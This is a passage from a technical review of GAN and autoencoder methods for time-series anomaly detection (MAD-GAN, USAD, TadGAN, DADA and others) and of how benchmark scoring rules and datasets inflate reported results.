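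The attackers in these recordings manipulated the plants but did not compute perturbations to evade MAD-GAN. Good results on SWaT are therefore not evidence that the model resists adversarial perturbations.

To save computing time, Li and colleagues reduced the signals to the first five principal components for SWaT and the first eight for WADI. This removes any disturbance orthogonal to those components before the window reaches the GAN, so such a disturbance cannot affect the reconstruction error.

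The table shows the main results, with an added row for a detector that flags every reading. EGAN is a GAN-based method that trains an encoder together with the generator.

| Method | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT F1 | WADI precision | WADI recall | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 72.6% | 52.6% | 0.61 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| EGAN | 40.6% | 67.7% | 0.51 | 11.3% | 37.8% | 0.17 |
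| MAD-GAN, best F1 | 99.0% | 63.7% | 0.77 | 41.4% | 33.9% | 0.37 |
| MAD-GAN, best recall | 12.2% | 99.98% | 0.22 | 6.5% | 99.99% | 0.12 |
| Flag every reading | 12.0% | 100% | 0.21 | 6.0% | 100% | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues treat recall as the main measure because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. But where MAD-GAN's recall is nearly perfect, its precision is almost the same as if it had flagged every reading. They also state that the method detected every anomalous point on SWaT without false alarms, which their own table contradicts. At the best F1, MAD-GAN missed more than a third of the anomalous readings.

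On KDDCUP99, a collection of network intrusions, EGAN did slightly better than MAD-GAN, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.90.

Training was unstable. With windows of 180 readings, recall rose quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated for the rest of the 100 epochs. A statistical measure of the difference between generated and real samples did not reflect this instability, settling at a low value after 30 to 50 epochs. An operator without labelled attacks would therefore have no obvious way to pick a good epoch. Li and colleagues report the best results separately for precision, recall and F1, and selecting those results requires labels. They also found that the model became slow with windows of more than 200 readings.

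F1 depends heavily on the settings. In a comparison on SWaT with windows of 30 readings, it was 0.37 with five principal components and between 0.22 and 0.24 with every other number tested, all far below the best result of 0.77.

*Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version of the method, called GAN-AD. It had an F1 of 0.75 on SWaT, compared with 0.23 for detection from the residuals of principal component analysis. Much of the advantage depended on combining the signals. When the GAN monitored one sensor or actuator at a time, its F1 never exceeded 0.18, and a cumulative-sum chart, a classical method that adds up deviations from the normal mean, did better on eight of the nine signals tested.

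TAnoGAN was an attempt to make the approach work with little data. Bashar and Nayak tested it on 46 real series from the Numenta benchmark, each with between 1,000 and 22,000 readings. They gave the generator three LSTM layers of 32, 64 and 128 units and used a shallow discriminator, because a large one overfitted small data sets.

Bashar and Nayak's method ranked above eight others, including MAD-GAN and an LSTM autoencoder, on every measure except recall. They attribute its advantage over the autoencoder to adversarial training, but the comparison does not establish this, because the autoencoder, with layers of 256 and 512 units, may have been too large for such short series. They also set the threshold partly by inspecting the results, and acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the number of epochs.

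### BeatGAN

Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced BeatGAN in 2019 for heartbeat recordings. Its generator is an autoencoder, so it can reconstruct an input without a search, and training penalises reconstructions that the discriminator can recognise. Slightly flattening a heartbeat's peak may add little to the squared error, but a discriminator can learn to recognise the flattening. According to Cao and colleagues, the design regularises the reconstruction and makes it more stable.

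BeatGAN also enlarges the training set by time warping, which stretches some parts of a window and compresses others. Healthy heartbeats vary in timing, and the warped copies prepare the model for this variation. But if the warping covers a change in speed that a fault could cause, the model may also learn to reconstruct that fault.

Shentu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a General Time Series Anomaly Detector with Adaptive Bottlenecks*, compared BeatGAN with a plain autoencoder on five datasets. They used an affiliation-based F1, which measures how close alarms are in time to the true anomalies. Alarms at random times have a precision of about 50 per cent on this measure, so a detector that flags nearly everything scores about 67 per cent.

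| Data | Plain autoencoder | BeatGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Servers (SMD) | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Mars rover (MSL) | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Satellite (SMAP) | 50.5 | 69.7 |
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| eBay servers (PSM) | 75.0 | 73.8 |

BeatGAN's average is 3 points higher than the plain autoencoder's, but only because of the satellite data. On the other four collections, the autoencoder is ahead by about 1 point on average. The models differ in more than the discriminator, so neither figure isolates the effect of adversarial training.

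### USAD

*USAD* trains two autoencoders against each other. Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (2020) developed it for the telecommunications company Orange, which needed a detector it could retrain routinely. They considered ordinary GANs too unstable for this.

The autoencoders $R_1$ and $R_2$ share an encoder but have separate decoders. Training also feeds the output of $R_1$ into $R_2$, which gives a double reconstruction, $R_2(R_1(x))$. In epoch $n$, the losses are

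$$L_1 = \frac{1}{n}\|x-R_1(x)\| + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\|x-R_2(R_1(x))\|$$

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{n}\|x-R_2(x)\| - \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\|x-R_2(R_1(x))\|$$

Both networks learn to reproduce real windows. They compete over the double reconstruction, because $L_1$ is lower when the double reconstruction is close to $x$ and $L_2$ is lower when it is far from $x$. $R_2$ therefore acts somewhat like a discriminator, since its error is large for inputs that come from $R_1$ and small for real windows. The weight on ordinary reconstruction falls from 1 in the first epoch to 0.5 in the second and 0.1 in the tenth.

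These weights can cause trouble if training goes on for long. Suppose $R_1$ reproduced every window perfectly, so that $R_1(x) = x$. The loss of $R_2$ would then be

$$L_2 = \Big(\frac{2}{n}-1\Big)\|x-R_2(x)\|$$

From the third epoch, the factor in brackets is negative, and $R_2$ could lower its loss by reconstructing real windows badly. The method therefore depends on $R_1$ remaining imperfect, because otherwise $R_2$ cannot distinguish its two kinds of input. The formula also sets no limit on the error of the double reconstruction, so a limit has to come from elsewhere, such as an output layer with a bounded range.

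After training, the anomaly score combines the two distances:

$$A(x) = \alpha\|x-R_1(x)\| + \beta\|x-R_2(R_1(x))\|, \qquad \alpha+\beta = 1$$

The following numbers are invented. A normal window (2, 3, 4) has the reconstruction (2, 3, 4.2), at a distance of 0.2 from the window, and the double reconstruction (2, 3.3, 4.4), at a distance of 0.5. A mildly anomalous window (2, 3, 5) has the reconstruction (2, 3, 4), at a distance of 1, and the double reconstruction (2, 1.2, 2.6), at a distance of 3.

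| Weights (invented example) | Score, normal window | Score, anomalous window |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.47 | 2.8 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the anomaly triggers an alarm in the last two rows but not in the first, so an operator can change the sensitivity without retraining. If the true final reading was 4, $R_1$ restores it exactly, but the double reconstruction that triggers the alarm is further from the true window than the received window is.

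On SWaT, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 halved false positives, from 604 to 299, and reduced true positives by 4.5 per cent, from 35,616 to 34,028. F1 fell from 0.788 to 0.768, so the double reconstruction contributed a little to detection.

Audibert and colleagues compared USAD with five other methods, including OmniAnomaly and a plain autoencoder. For every method they used the threshold with the highest F1, which they could find only because they had labels.

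| Data and scoring | Autoencoder, F1 | OmniAnomaly, F1 | USAD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, no point adjustment | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| WADI, no point adjustment | 0.232 | 0.230 | 0.233 |
| SWaT, point adjustment | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| WADI, point adjustment | 0.356 | 0.417 | 0.430 |
| Servers, point adjustment | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| Satellite, point adjustment | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.819 |
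| Mars rover, point adjustment | 0.879 | 0.895 | 0.911 |

Without point adjustment, USAD's F1 is higher than the plain autoencoder's by 0.022 on SWaT and by about 0.001 on WADI. The larger gains all appear with point adjustment, which is a more lenient scoring rule. With it, the highest F1 on WADI, 0.620, even went to an isolation forest, which judges each reading separately by how easily random splits of the data isolate it.

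The autoencoder's F1 score of 0.770 on SWaT matches MAD-GAN's best F1, but the autoencoder in the MAD-GAN study scored only 0.61. The difference between the two groups' versions of the baseline is as large as the advantage that the MAD-GAN study attributed to the GAN.

USAD is one of the few methods with an ablation, which removes one component at a time. On the server, satellite and rover data, the complete method's F1 was 5.88 per cent higher than that of the same architecture without the adversarial phase, and 24.09 per cent higher than without the autoencoder phase. Adversarial training therefore helped here, but only in combination with ordinary reconstruction. The benchmark for these three collections uses point adjustment.

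Audibert and colleagues also added random noise to between 1 and 30 per cent of the time points in the SWaT training data. Performance hardly changed up to 5 per cent, fell slightly at 10 per cent, mainly because of false alarms, and dropped clearly at 30 per cent. Random noise is a mild form of contamination because it is hard for a network to learn to reproduce. A fault that recurs in the same form would be easier to learn, and the model might then fail to flag it.

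USAD's clearest advantage is speed. It needs no recurrent network and no code search, and its epochs were on average 547 times shorter than OmniAnomaly's. On SWaT, an epoch took 0.06 minutes instead of 13. In a trial on 60 days of Orange's own advertising data, which included no competing detector, USAD achieved an F1 of 0.69 without point adjustment, compared with about 0.50 for flagging everything. It detected one configuration error within 30 minutes, whereas the operators had needed 24 hours.

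Researchers still use USAD as a baseline. It is the deep-learning baseline in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), and *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) runs the original code with windows of 50 readings. *FourStat* describes USAD as two autoencoders with a common decoder and MAD-GAN as several generators with one discriminator, but in the original papers, USAD's autoencoders share the encoder and MAD-GAN has a single generator. Scores reported for USAD or MAD-GAN may therefore come from different designs.

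### TadGAN

Geiger and colleagues replace the code search with an encoder that learns together with the generator. Two further networks, called critics, take the place of the discriminator. The critic $C_x$ compares real windows with generated ones, and $C_z$ compares random codes with those from the encoder. A critic outputs a number of any size instead of a probability, with higher values for more realistic inputs. The two adversarial terms are

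$$V_X = \mathbb{E}_x[C_x(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[C_x(G(z))]$$

$$V_Z = \mathbb{E}_z[C_z(z)] - \mathbb{E}_x[C_z(\mathrm{enc}(x))]$$

and the complete objective is

$$\min_{\mathrm{enc},\,G}\;\max_{C_x,\,C_z}\; V_X + V_Z + \mathbb{E}_x\|x-G(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|$$

A penalty keeps the slope of each critic close to 1, so small changes in the input cannot abruptly change the critic's output. Geiger and colleagues chose this Wasserstein loss to avoid mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of window.

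The last term of the objective is the cycle consistency loss, which penalises differences between a window and its reconstruction from its code. Without it, the encoder and generator could score well with both critics by producing realistic windows unrelated to the input. This term is the loss of an ordinary autoencoder, up to squaring, so TadGAN can be regarded as an autoencoder with two adversarial penalties.

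TadGAN takes the median of each reading's overlapping reconstructions. It can then compute the reconstruction error in three ways:

- The point-wise error is the absolute difference $|x_t-\hat{x}_t|$ at a single time step.
- The area error is the absolute value of the average signed difference between the two curves over a stretch of length $2l$ around $t$:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{2l}\left|\int_{t-l}^{t+l}(x_u-\hat{x}_u)\,du\right|$$

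- The third error uses dynamic time warping (DTW), which aligns two stretches in time before it compares them. An alignment $W$ matches each reading with one or more readings of the other curve, in order. If it contains $K$ matches with distances $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the error is

$$s_t = \min_W \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Suppose the received stretch is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the same pulse one step too early. The point-wise error is 1 at two time steps. The area error is zero because the differences cancel, and the DTW error is zero because the alignment matches the pulses. Both measures avoid false alarms when a model gets the timing slightly wrong, but they can also hide a real delay. A constant offset of 0.2 gives an area error of 0.2, which is easier to detect than the point-wise error if random noise averages out over the stretch.

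TadGAN converts the reconstruction error and the output of $C_x$ into standard deviations from their means, then adds or multiplies the results. Multiplication needs care because two values of −2 give the same product as two values of +2. The threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean score in a sliding window covering a third of the series. A second rule, which also requires no labels, discards weaker alarms that don't stand out from the rest.

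The test used 11 data sets from NASA, Yahoo and Numenta, with 492 series and 2,349 known anomalies. An anomaly counted as found if any alarm overlapped it. The table gives the average F1 for each way of computing the score.

| Reconstruction error | Alone | Multiplied by critic score | Added to critic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | 0.594 | 0.609 | 0.606 |
| Area | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.623 |
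| DTW | 0.618 | 0.629 | 0.620 |

The critic alone had an average F1 of 0.290 and scored close to zero on several data sets. Geiger and colleagues suggest that it behaves unpredictably on anomalies because it has learned only to separate real windows from generated ones, which need not resemble machine faults. Adding the critic to the reconstruction error raised F1 by 0.002 to 0.023.

The paper reports an average F1 of 0.700 for TadGAN, compared with 0.623 for an LSTM forecaster and 0.599 for ARIMA, a classical statistical forecasting method. But the TadGAN figure uses the best variant for each data set, which an operator could not select without labels, and the individual scores average 0.693 rather than 0.700. The best single variant, DTW multiplied by the critic score, averages 0.629, which is only 0.006 above the LSTM forecaster, and it beats the forecaster on five of the 11 data sets.

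MAD-GAN averaged 0.35 in the same test and did worse than ARIMA on every data set. This suggests that a learned encoder works better than a code search, although MAD-GAN was designed for series with many channels.

The study does not test TadGAN without its critics, so the closest comparison is with an LSTM autoencoder. Using point-wise errors, the autoencoder had an average F1 of 0.549 and TadGAN 0.594. The whole difference comes from two synthetic Yahoo data sets whose anomalies are almost all single points, where TadGAN scored about 0.61 and the autoencoder about 0.21. On the other nine data sets, the autoencoder averaged 0.626 and TadGAN 0.590. The networks also differ in size and layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it gives little support to a general benefit.

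Geiger and colleagues expect that better reconstruction might make a model reproduce anomalies too, and they call for more research on how reconstruction quality relates to detection.

### DADA

Shentu and colleagues changed both the training data and the adversary. Their model, DADA, learns from about 400 million time points from many fields and detects anomalies in new data sets without further training. It also trains on abnormal series. The researchers took some of these from labelled collections and made others by mirroring, stretching, rescaling or otherwise altering parts of normal series.

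A feature extractor $\phi$ converts a partly hidden window into features. It includes a pool of bottlenecks with between 16 and 256 numbers, and a small network selects three of them for each input. Two decoders then use the features, one for normal series and one for abnormal series. Their losses are

$$L_n = \sum\|x_n-\mathrm{dec}_n(\phi(x_n))\|^2$$

$$L_a = \sum\|(x_a-\mathrm{dec}_a(\phi(x_a)))\odot y\|^2$$

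where $x_n$ is a normal series, $x_a$ is an abnormal one, and $y$ is 1 at anomalous readings and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts the normal decoder to lower $L_n$ and the anomaly decoder to lower $L_a$. It adjusts the feature extractor to lower $L_n$ but raise $L_a$. The anomaly decoder therefore learns to reconstruct anomalies as well as it can, while the extractor learns features that make this difficult. If a decoder trained for the purpose cannot recover the anomalies, the features probably contain little information about them. After training, DADA discards the anomaly decoder.

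DADA reconstructs each window under five pairs of complementary masks and uses the variance of the reconstructions at each time step as the anomaly score, assuming that normal readings have stable reconstructions. The score does not compare the reconstruction with the received reading. A reconstruction can be stable but wrong, so a low score does not guarantee an accurate repair.

DADA's affiliation-based F1 was 84.6 on the server data, 78.5 on the rover, 75.4 on the satellite, 74.6 on SWaT and 82.3 on the eBay servers. It beat the best of 19 competing methods by 0.2 to 1.4 points on each collection, although all 19 had trained on data from the same collection. Removing the labelled anomalies and using only artificial ones changed the results by about half a point at most.

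An ablation on the server, rover and satellite data separates the adversarial part from the rest.

| Pool of bottlenecks | Two decoders | Adversarial training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 71.2 |
| yes | no | no | 77.8 |
| yes | no | yes | 74.8 |
| yes | yes | no | 63.2 |
| no | yes | yes | 74.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 79.5 |

In DADA, the pool of bottlenecks alone adds 6.6 points. With the pool in place, the two decoders and the adversarial training together add a further 1.7, but either one without the other lowers the score. The model that directly maximises the reconstruction error of abnormal series scores worst. Shentu and colleagues explain that a decoder can maximise this error with arbitrary output, which damages what the encoder learns about normal patterns. USAD's second autoencoder also maximises an error directly, but it does so on reconstructions of normal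 windows, so whether the DADA result holds for USAD would need testing.

Shentu and colleagues also tested contamination. They inserted artificial anomalies into the pretraining data and let the model treat the altered series as normal.

| Share of contamination | Servers | Mars rover | SWaT | Satellite | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6 | 78.5 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
| 0.1% | 84.5 | 78.1 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
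| 5% | 83.3 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 77.3 |
| 10% | 83.0 | 76.5 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 76.6 |

DADA's average falls by only 1.6 points at 10 per cent contamination. But DADA never trains on the series it later monitors, so the inserted anomalies came from other sources. When a detector is trained on one machine's archive, the same fault may appear many times in training and again in operation. That is closer to the problem that RSM-GAN, a GAN for contaminated seasonal data, was designed to solve. DADA's training also includes other abnormal series with correct labels, which an ordinary autoencoder lacks, and these may counteract some of the contamination.

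## Re-examinations of the detection benchmarks

Most of the high F1 scores in the detection experiments depend on point adjustment and on a few test datasets. Later studies rescored the same detectors without the adjustment, compared them with very simple methods, and replaced the test data.

### Point adjustment

Point adjustment counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector raises at least one alarm inside it. It doesn't change alarms outside the segments, so it can raise F1 but never lower it.

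Take a series of 1,000 readings with one anomalous segment of 100, and a detector that flags 5 per cent of the readings at random. On average it flags 5 anomalous readings and 45 normal ones, so its precision is 0.10, its recall 0.05 and its F1 about 0.07. The chance that it misses the segment altogether is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. In the other 99.4 per cent of cases, adjustment credits it with all 100 anomalous readings:

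$$\text{precision} = \frac{100}{100+45} \approx 0.69, \quad \text{recall} = 1, \quad F_1 \approx 0.82$$

Randomly flagging only 3 per cent of readings works even better. It still hits the segment 95 per cent of the time, and when it does, F1 is about 0.88. The effect depends on segment length. If the same 100 anomalous readings form ten segments of 10, randomly flagging 5 per cent of readings hits only about 40 per cent of the segments, and F1 is about 0.43.

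Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), showed that a random score can get an adjusted F1 close to 1 if the segments are long enough. They then compared seven published detectors with three scores that involve no learning: a random number for each window, the input window's distance from zero, and the reconstruction error of an LSTM encoder-decoder with random weights. Such a network outputs values near zero, so its error is also roughly the input's distance from zero.

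| Anomaly score | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, plain F1 | Servers, adjusted F1 | Servers, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 | 0.938 | 0.426 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.417 | 0.223 | 0.944 | 0.474 |
| MSCRED | 0.868 | 0.662 | 0.346 | 0.087 | 0.389 | 0.097 |
| GDN (a forecaster) | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.570 | 0.716 | 0.529 |
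| Random numbers | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 | 0.804 | 0.080 |
| Size of the input | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 | 0.896 | 0.494 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 | 0.893 | 0.466 |

With adjustment, random numbers score higher than all seven detectors on four of the five collections, including the rover and satellite data. The exception is the server data, where anomalous segments average only 90 readings and make up about 4 per cent of the test data.

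The reconstruction models arguably look worse on the plain scores. USAD beat the better of the two input-based scores only on SWaT, by 0.002, and OmniAnomaly never did. On the satellite data, OmniAnomaly's plain F1 was 0.227, which is what a detector would get by flagging every reading. GDN beat both input-based scores on four collections, but not on the rover data.

Kim and colleagues took some scores from the original papers and reproduced others. They chose each method's threshold to maximise F1 on the test data, so all the figures are optimistic.

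### The case for adjustment, and its alternatives

Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018 because an operator who receives one alarm during an incident can inspect the whole episode, so further alarms add little. Plain F1 heavily penalises a detector that flags only a small part of each incident. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the example of a detector with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.20, whose F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85 with adjustment. Its alarms touch segments containing 79 per cent of the anomalous readings, which might well satisfy an operator.

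The labels are another reason not to rely on plain F1. Kim and colleagues found windows in SWaT that are labelled anomalous but look more like normal data than like the other anomalies. A detector that doesn't flag them loses recall, perhaps unfairly.

Needing only one alarm per incident is a reason to count incidents, but not to count one lucky alarm as 100 correct readings while each false alarm counts as one error. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score for this situation, which combines the share of segments found with the ordinary precision of the readings flagged. It also describes variants that require an early alarm or credit only the readings after the first alarm. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gives less credit for later detection. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which credits a whole segment only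 if the detector has flagged more than K per cent of it.

The table applies several of these rules to the random detector that flags 5 per cent of readings.

| Scoring rule | F1 of the random detector |
|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.07 |
| Point adjustment | 0.82 |
| Adjustment only from the first alarm onwards | about 0.72 |
| Adjustment only if an alarm comes in the first 10 readings | 0.82 in 40% of cases, otherwise 0 |
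| PA%K with K = 10 | about 0.07 in 99% of cases |
| Composite F-score | 0.18 |

The composite score, like point adjustment, counts an anomaly as detected if the operator gets at least one alarm during it, but it does not give high scores to random guessing. PA%K also meets both aims but requires a choice of K. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging over all values of K from 0 to 100, which gave 0.88 for a trained encoder-decoder on SWaT and 0.41 for random numbers.

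### Flaws in the test sets

A better scoring rule cannot help if the labels are wrong or the anomalies are obvious. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and server collections by plotting the series and trying to solve them with one line of code. They allowed only basic operations such as means, standard deviations and differences. For Yahoo, a typical line flags a reading if its jump from the previous one is unusually large:

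$$|x_t-x_{t-1}| > u\,m_t + c\,s_t + b$$

Here $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent jumps, $u$ is 0 or 1, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. With this rule and a variant that uses signed jumps, they solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series.

The one-line rule uses constants chosen separately for each series, which requires labels, so nobody could deploy it as a detector. But its results show how little a model needs to learn to do well on these data. The rule solved 97 of the 100 series in Yahoo A2, where the small wavelet autoencoder had its best F1, 0.986. It solved at least 77 per cent of the series in every synthetic Yahoo set, two of which accounted for TadGAN's entire advantage over an LSTM autoencoder.

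In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly changes the values by orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal becomes constant, and a test for three equal readings in a row detects the change. Wu and Keogh considered only perhaps 10 per cent of the NASA series even mildly challenging.

Wrong or missing labels can cause the opposite problem and make a good detector look bad. One rover recording contains three frozen stretches that look essentially identical, but only one has an anomaly label. The New York taxi series has five labelled anomalies, and Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserve a label just as much, including Independence Day and a street protest. The label for the New York marathon actually marks the clock change on the same day. A model that reconstructs ordinary days well and these unusual days poorly would be given false positives for correctly detecting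 the unlabelled events.

In some NASA test series, a single anomaly covers most of the readings. Such an anomaly is hardly a rare event, and its length makes point adjustment extremely lenient. In the Yahoo data, anomalies cluster near the end of the series, so a program that always flags the last reading has a good chance of success.

Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the labelers may have had information that is not in the data, but they still recommend abandoning all four collections. Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series with exactly one anomaly each, which a detector only has to locate. Some of the anomalies have outside confirmation. For one blood-flow recording, for example, an electrocardiogram taken at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat. The researchers created many others by altering clean data. In one walking record, they replaced a right-foot step with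 a step of the injured left foot.

Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), criticise this archive for labelling only the most prominent anomaly in each series. They argue that real series usually contain several, so other suspicious stretches are left marked as normal. They also see less reason to discard easy series, since sophisticated methods often fail on them.

Wu and Keogh did not study SWaT and WADI, but these datasets have problems too. Researchers use different subsets of WADI's sensors, often without saying which. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested USAD on a version with 127 sensors and on one with 112 sensors and fewer labelled anomalies. USAD's plain F1 was 0.279 on the first and 0.535 on the second. That difference is many times larger than the gains that papers usually report for a new model.

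### Linear reconstruction against deep models

Sarfraz and colleagues also asked whether deep networks were needed. Their main baseline was PCA reconstruction error, with 30 components for SWaT and WADI and 10 for the servers. PCA treats time steps separately, so shuffling the test series would not change the error at any of them. The table gives plain F1. TranAD is a transformer-based reconstruction model with an adversarial training phase.

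| Method | SWaT | WADI, 127 sensors | WADI, 112 sensors | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 | 0.511 | 0.457 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.773 | 0.281 | 0.441 | 0.415 |
| USAD | 0.772 | 0.279 | 0.535 | 0.426 |
| Size of the reading | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.404 |

PCA came first on all four. It can reconstruct some extreme faults perfectly and therefore miss them, so its success reflects the test data as much as the method. Most of the anomalies that any method finds here seem to be unusual combinations of sensor values at a single moment, so modelling how the series changes over time adds little.

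Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate the outputs of each of several trained networks. On SWaT, TranAD had an F1 of 0.799 and its linear copy 0.800. On the smaller WADI version, TranAD had 0.511 and the copy 0.572. GDN's copy was slightly worse than the original on both datasets. They did not make linear copies of USAD or OmniAnomaly, so the finding that deep detectors behave almost linearly covers only some of them.

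PCA's lead on SWaT is less secure than it appears in the table. Sarfraz and colleagues chose the threshold using the test labels, as the earlier papers had, and reported each method's results with the error normalisation that suited it best. If every method normalises errors by the median and interquartile range, GDN has an F1 of 0.810 on SWaT and PCA has 0.756. Without normalisation, PCA leads by 0.802 to 0.767. PCA's best area under the precision-recall curve on SWaT (0.744) is below those of GDN (0.762) and TranAD (0.764). PCA's lead on WADI is larger and holds on both measures.

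### A cleaned benchmark

Liu and Paparrizos tried to fix the data, the scoring and the tuning together. Their collection, TSB-AD, has 870 single-channel and 200 multi-channel series from 40 datasets. Four annotators removed series with the flaws described above and used a range of detectors to check the labels. They took it as a sign of good labelling if at least one detector could isolate the labelled anomaly. This probably biases the collection somewhat towards anomalies that existing methods can find, although they also kept some hard cases.

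One re-examination set aside part of the data for tuning, used it to choose one configuration of each method, and compared the methods on the remaining series. Its preferred measure is VUS-PR, which extends the area under the precision-recall curve by allowing a tolerance zone around each labelled segment and combining the results across zone widths. An alarm slightly before or after the labelled start therefore still earns partial credit.

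| Method | Single-channel place (of 32) | VUS-PR | Multi-channel place (of 23) | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.31 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | 5 | 0.39 | not tested | |
| USAD | 8 | 0.36 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Convolutional forecaster | 12 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.31 |
| OmniAnomaly | 17 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Plain autoencoder | 21 | 0.26 | 6 | 0.30 |
| TranAD | 22 | 0.26 | 21 | 0.18 |
| Donut (a VAE) | 30 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.26 |

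On single-channel series, PCA applied to whole windows instead of single time steps ranked first, followed by two statistical methods and one based on clustering. On multi-channel data, the top six methods score almost the same. Liu and Paparrizos ran the main experiment once with a fixed random seed, so a gap of 0.01 between these scores means very little.

The average ranking also depends on the mix of datasets, because methods that lead on some fall far behind on others. On the multi-channel server data, PCA scored 0.36 and the plain autoencoder 0.30, but OmniAnomaly only 0.17 and USAD 0.16. On SWaT, the plain autoencoder was the best of all 23 methods with 0.58, while OmniAnomaly and USAD had 0.15 each. OmniAnomaly and USAD did better on heartbeat recordings, scoring 0.35 and 0.32 in one such collection, compared with 0.06 for the plain autoencoder.

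TSB-AD was also an early test of time-series foundation models, large networks pretrained on series from many fields. MOMENT reconstructs hidden parts of a series, while TimesFM and Chronos forecast it and use the forecast error to detect anomalies. TimesFM came first and Chronos third on series with isolated anomalous points, but they ranked only 15th and 19th overall among single-channel methods because they did poorly on longer anomalies.

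MOMENT ranked fifth, but its pretraining data included anomaly detection datasets. On series that its developers had held out of pretraining, the fine-tuned version's VUS-PR fell from 0.39 to 0.14, while that of KShapeAD, a clustering method, fell only from 0.40 to 0.32. Much of MOMENT's apparent accuracy may therefore come from pretraining on the test series.

### Standings in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison is *TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They ran 46 methods on 1,635 single-channel series and 40 methods on 29 multi-channel datasets, using the same procedure throughout. They also surveyed 100 earlier studies and found that more than half used at most four multi-channel datasets. In addition, they found differences in procedure that results tables don't show. For instance, some programs drop the last batch of test data if it is incomplete, so two detectors with different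 batch sizes are scored on different readings.

On single-channel series, k-means clustering, a wavelet method, the graph-based method Series2Graph and a one-class support vector machine did best. On multi-channel data, three neural networks (TimesNet, CATCH and DAGMM) and two simple methods (k-nearest neighbours and k-means) did best. None of the three networks is a GAN, but DAGMM combines an autoencoder with a density model.

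TAB partly confirms TSB-AD's findings. Both studies found that simple methods perform best on single-channel series and that deep networks are more useful for isolated points than for longer anomalies. They disagree about much of the multi-channel ranking. TimesNet and k-nearest neighbours rank among the best methods in TAB, but 19th and 20th of 23 in TSB-AD. Liu and Paparrizos call foundation models promising, while Qiu and colleagues describe them as "relatively poor" so far.

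No later study has settled the matter. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (October 2026) still notes that no detector suits all data, and Liu, Lee and Paparrizos use the same point in *TSB-AutoAD* to argue for automating the choice of detector. Among the newer papers that use TSB-AD, *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment and *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) tests a multi-scale autoencoder.

TSB-AD scores still come from a somewhat artificial task. The protocol that Coulaud and colleagues follow normalises each series using the mean and standard deviation of its whole length, and scores the training part as well as the test part. An operator watching a live signal can't compute those statistics because they depend on future values.

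The new measures also have weaknesses. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on six benchmarks and counted how often one reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, this happened on at most 11 per cent of series for affiliation-based F1, and on at most 2 per cent for PA%K and measures based on precision and recall. Reporting the best of three attempts raises the share for affiliation-based F1 above a quarter, and reporting the best of 41 raises it to 98 per cent. The shares for VUS-PR and PA%K hardly change, except on one benchmark when the number of attempts is high. Choosing the training epoch or random seed with the best test score has a similar effect, and several of the GAN experiments made choices of this kind.

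### Published claims after rescoring

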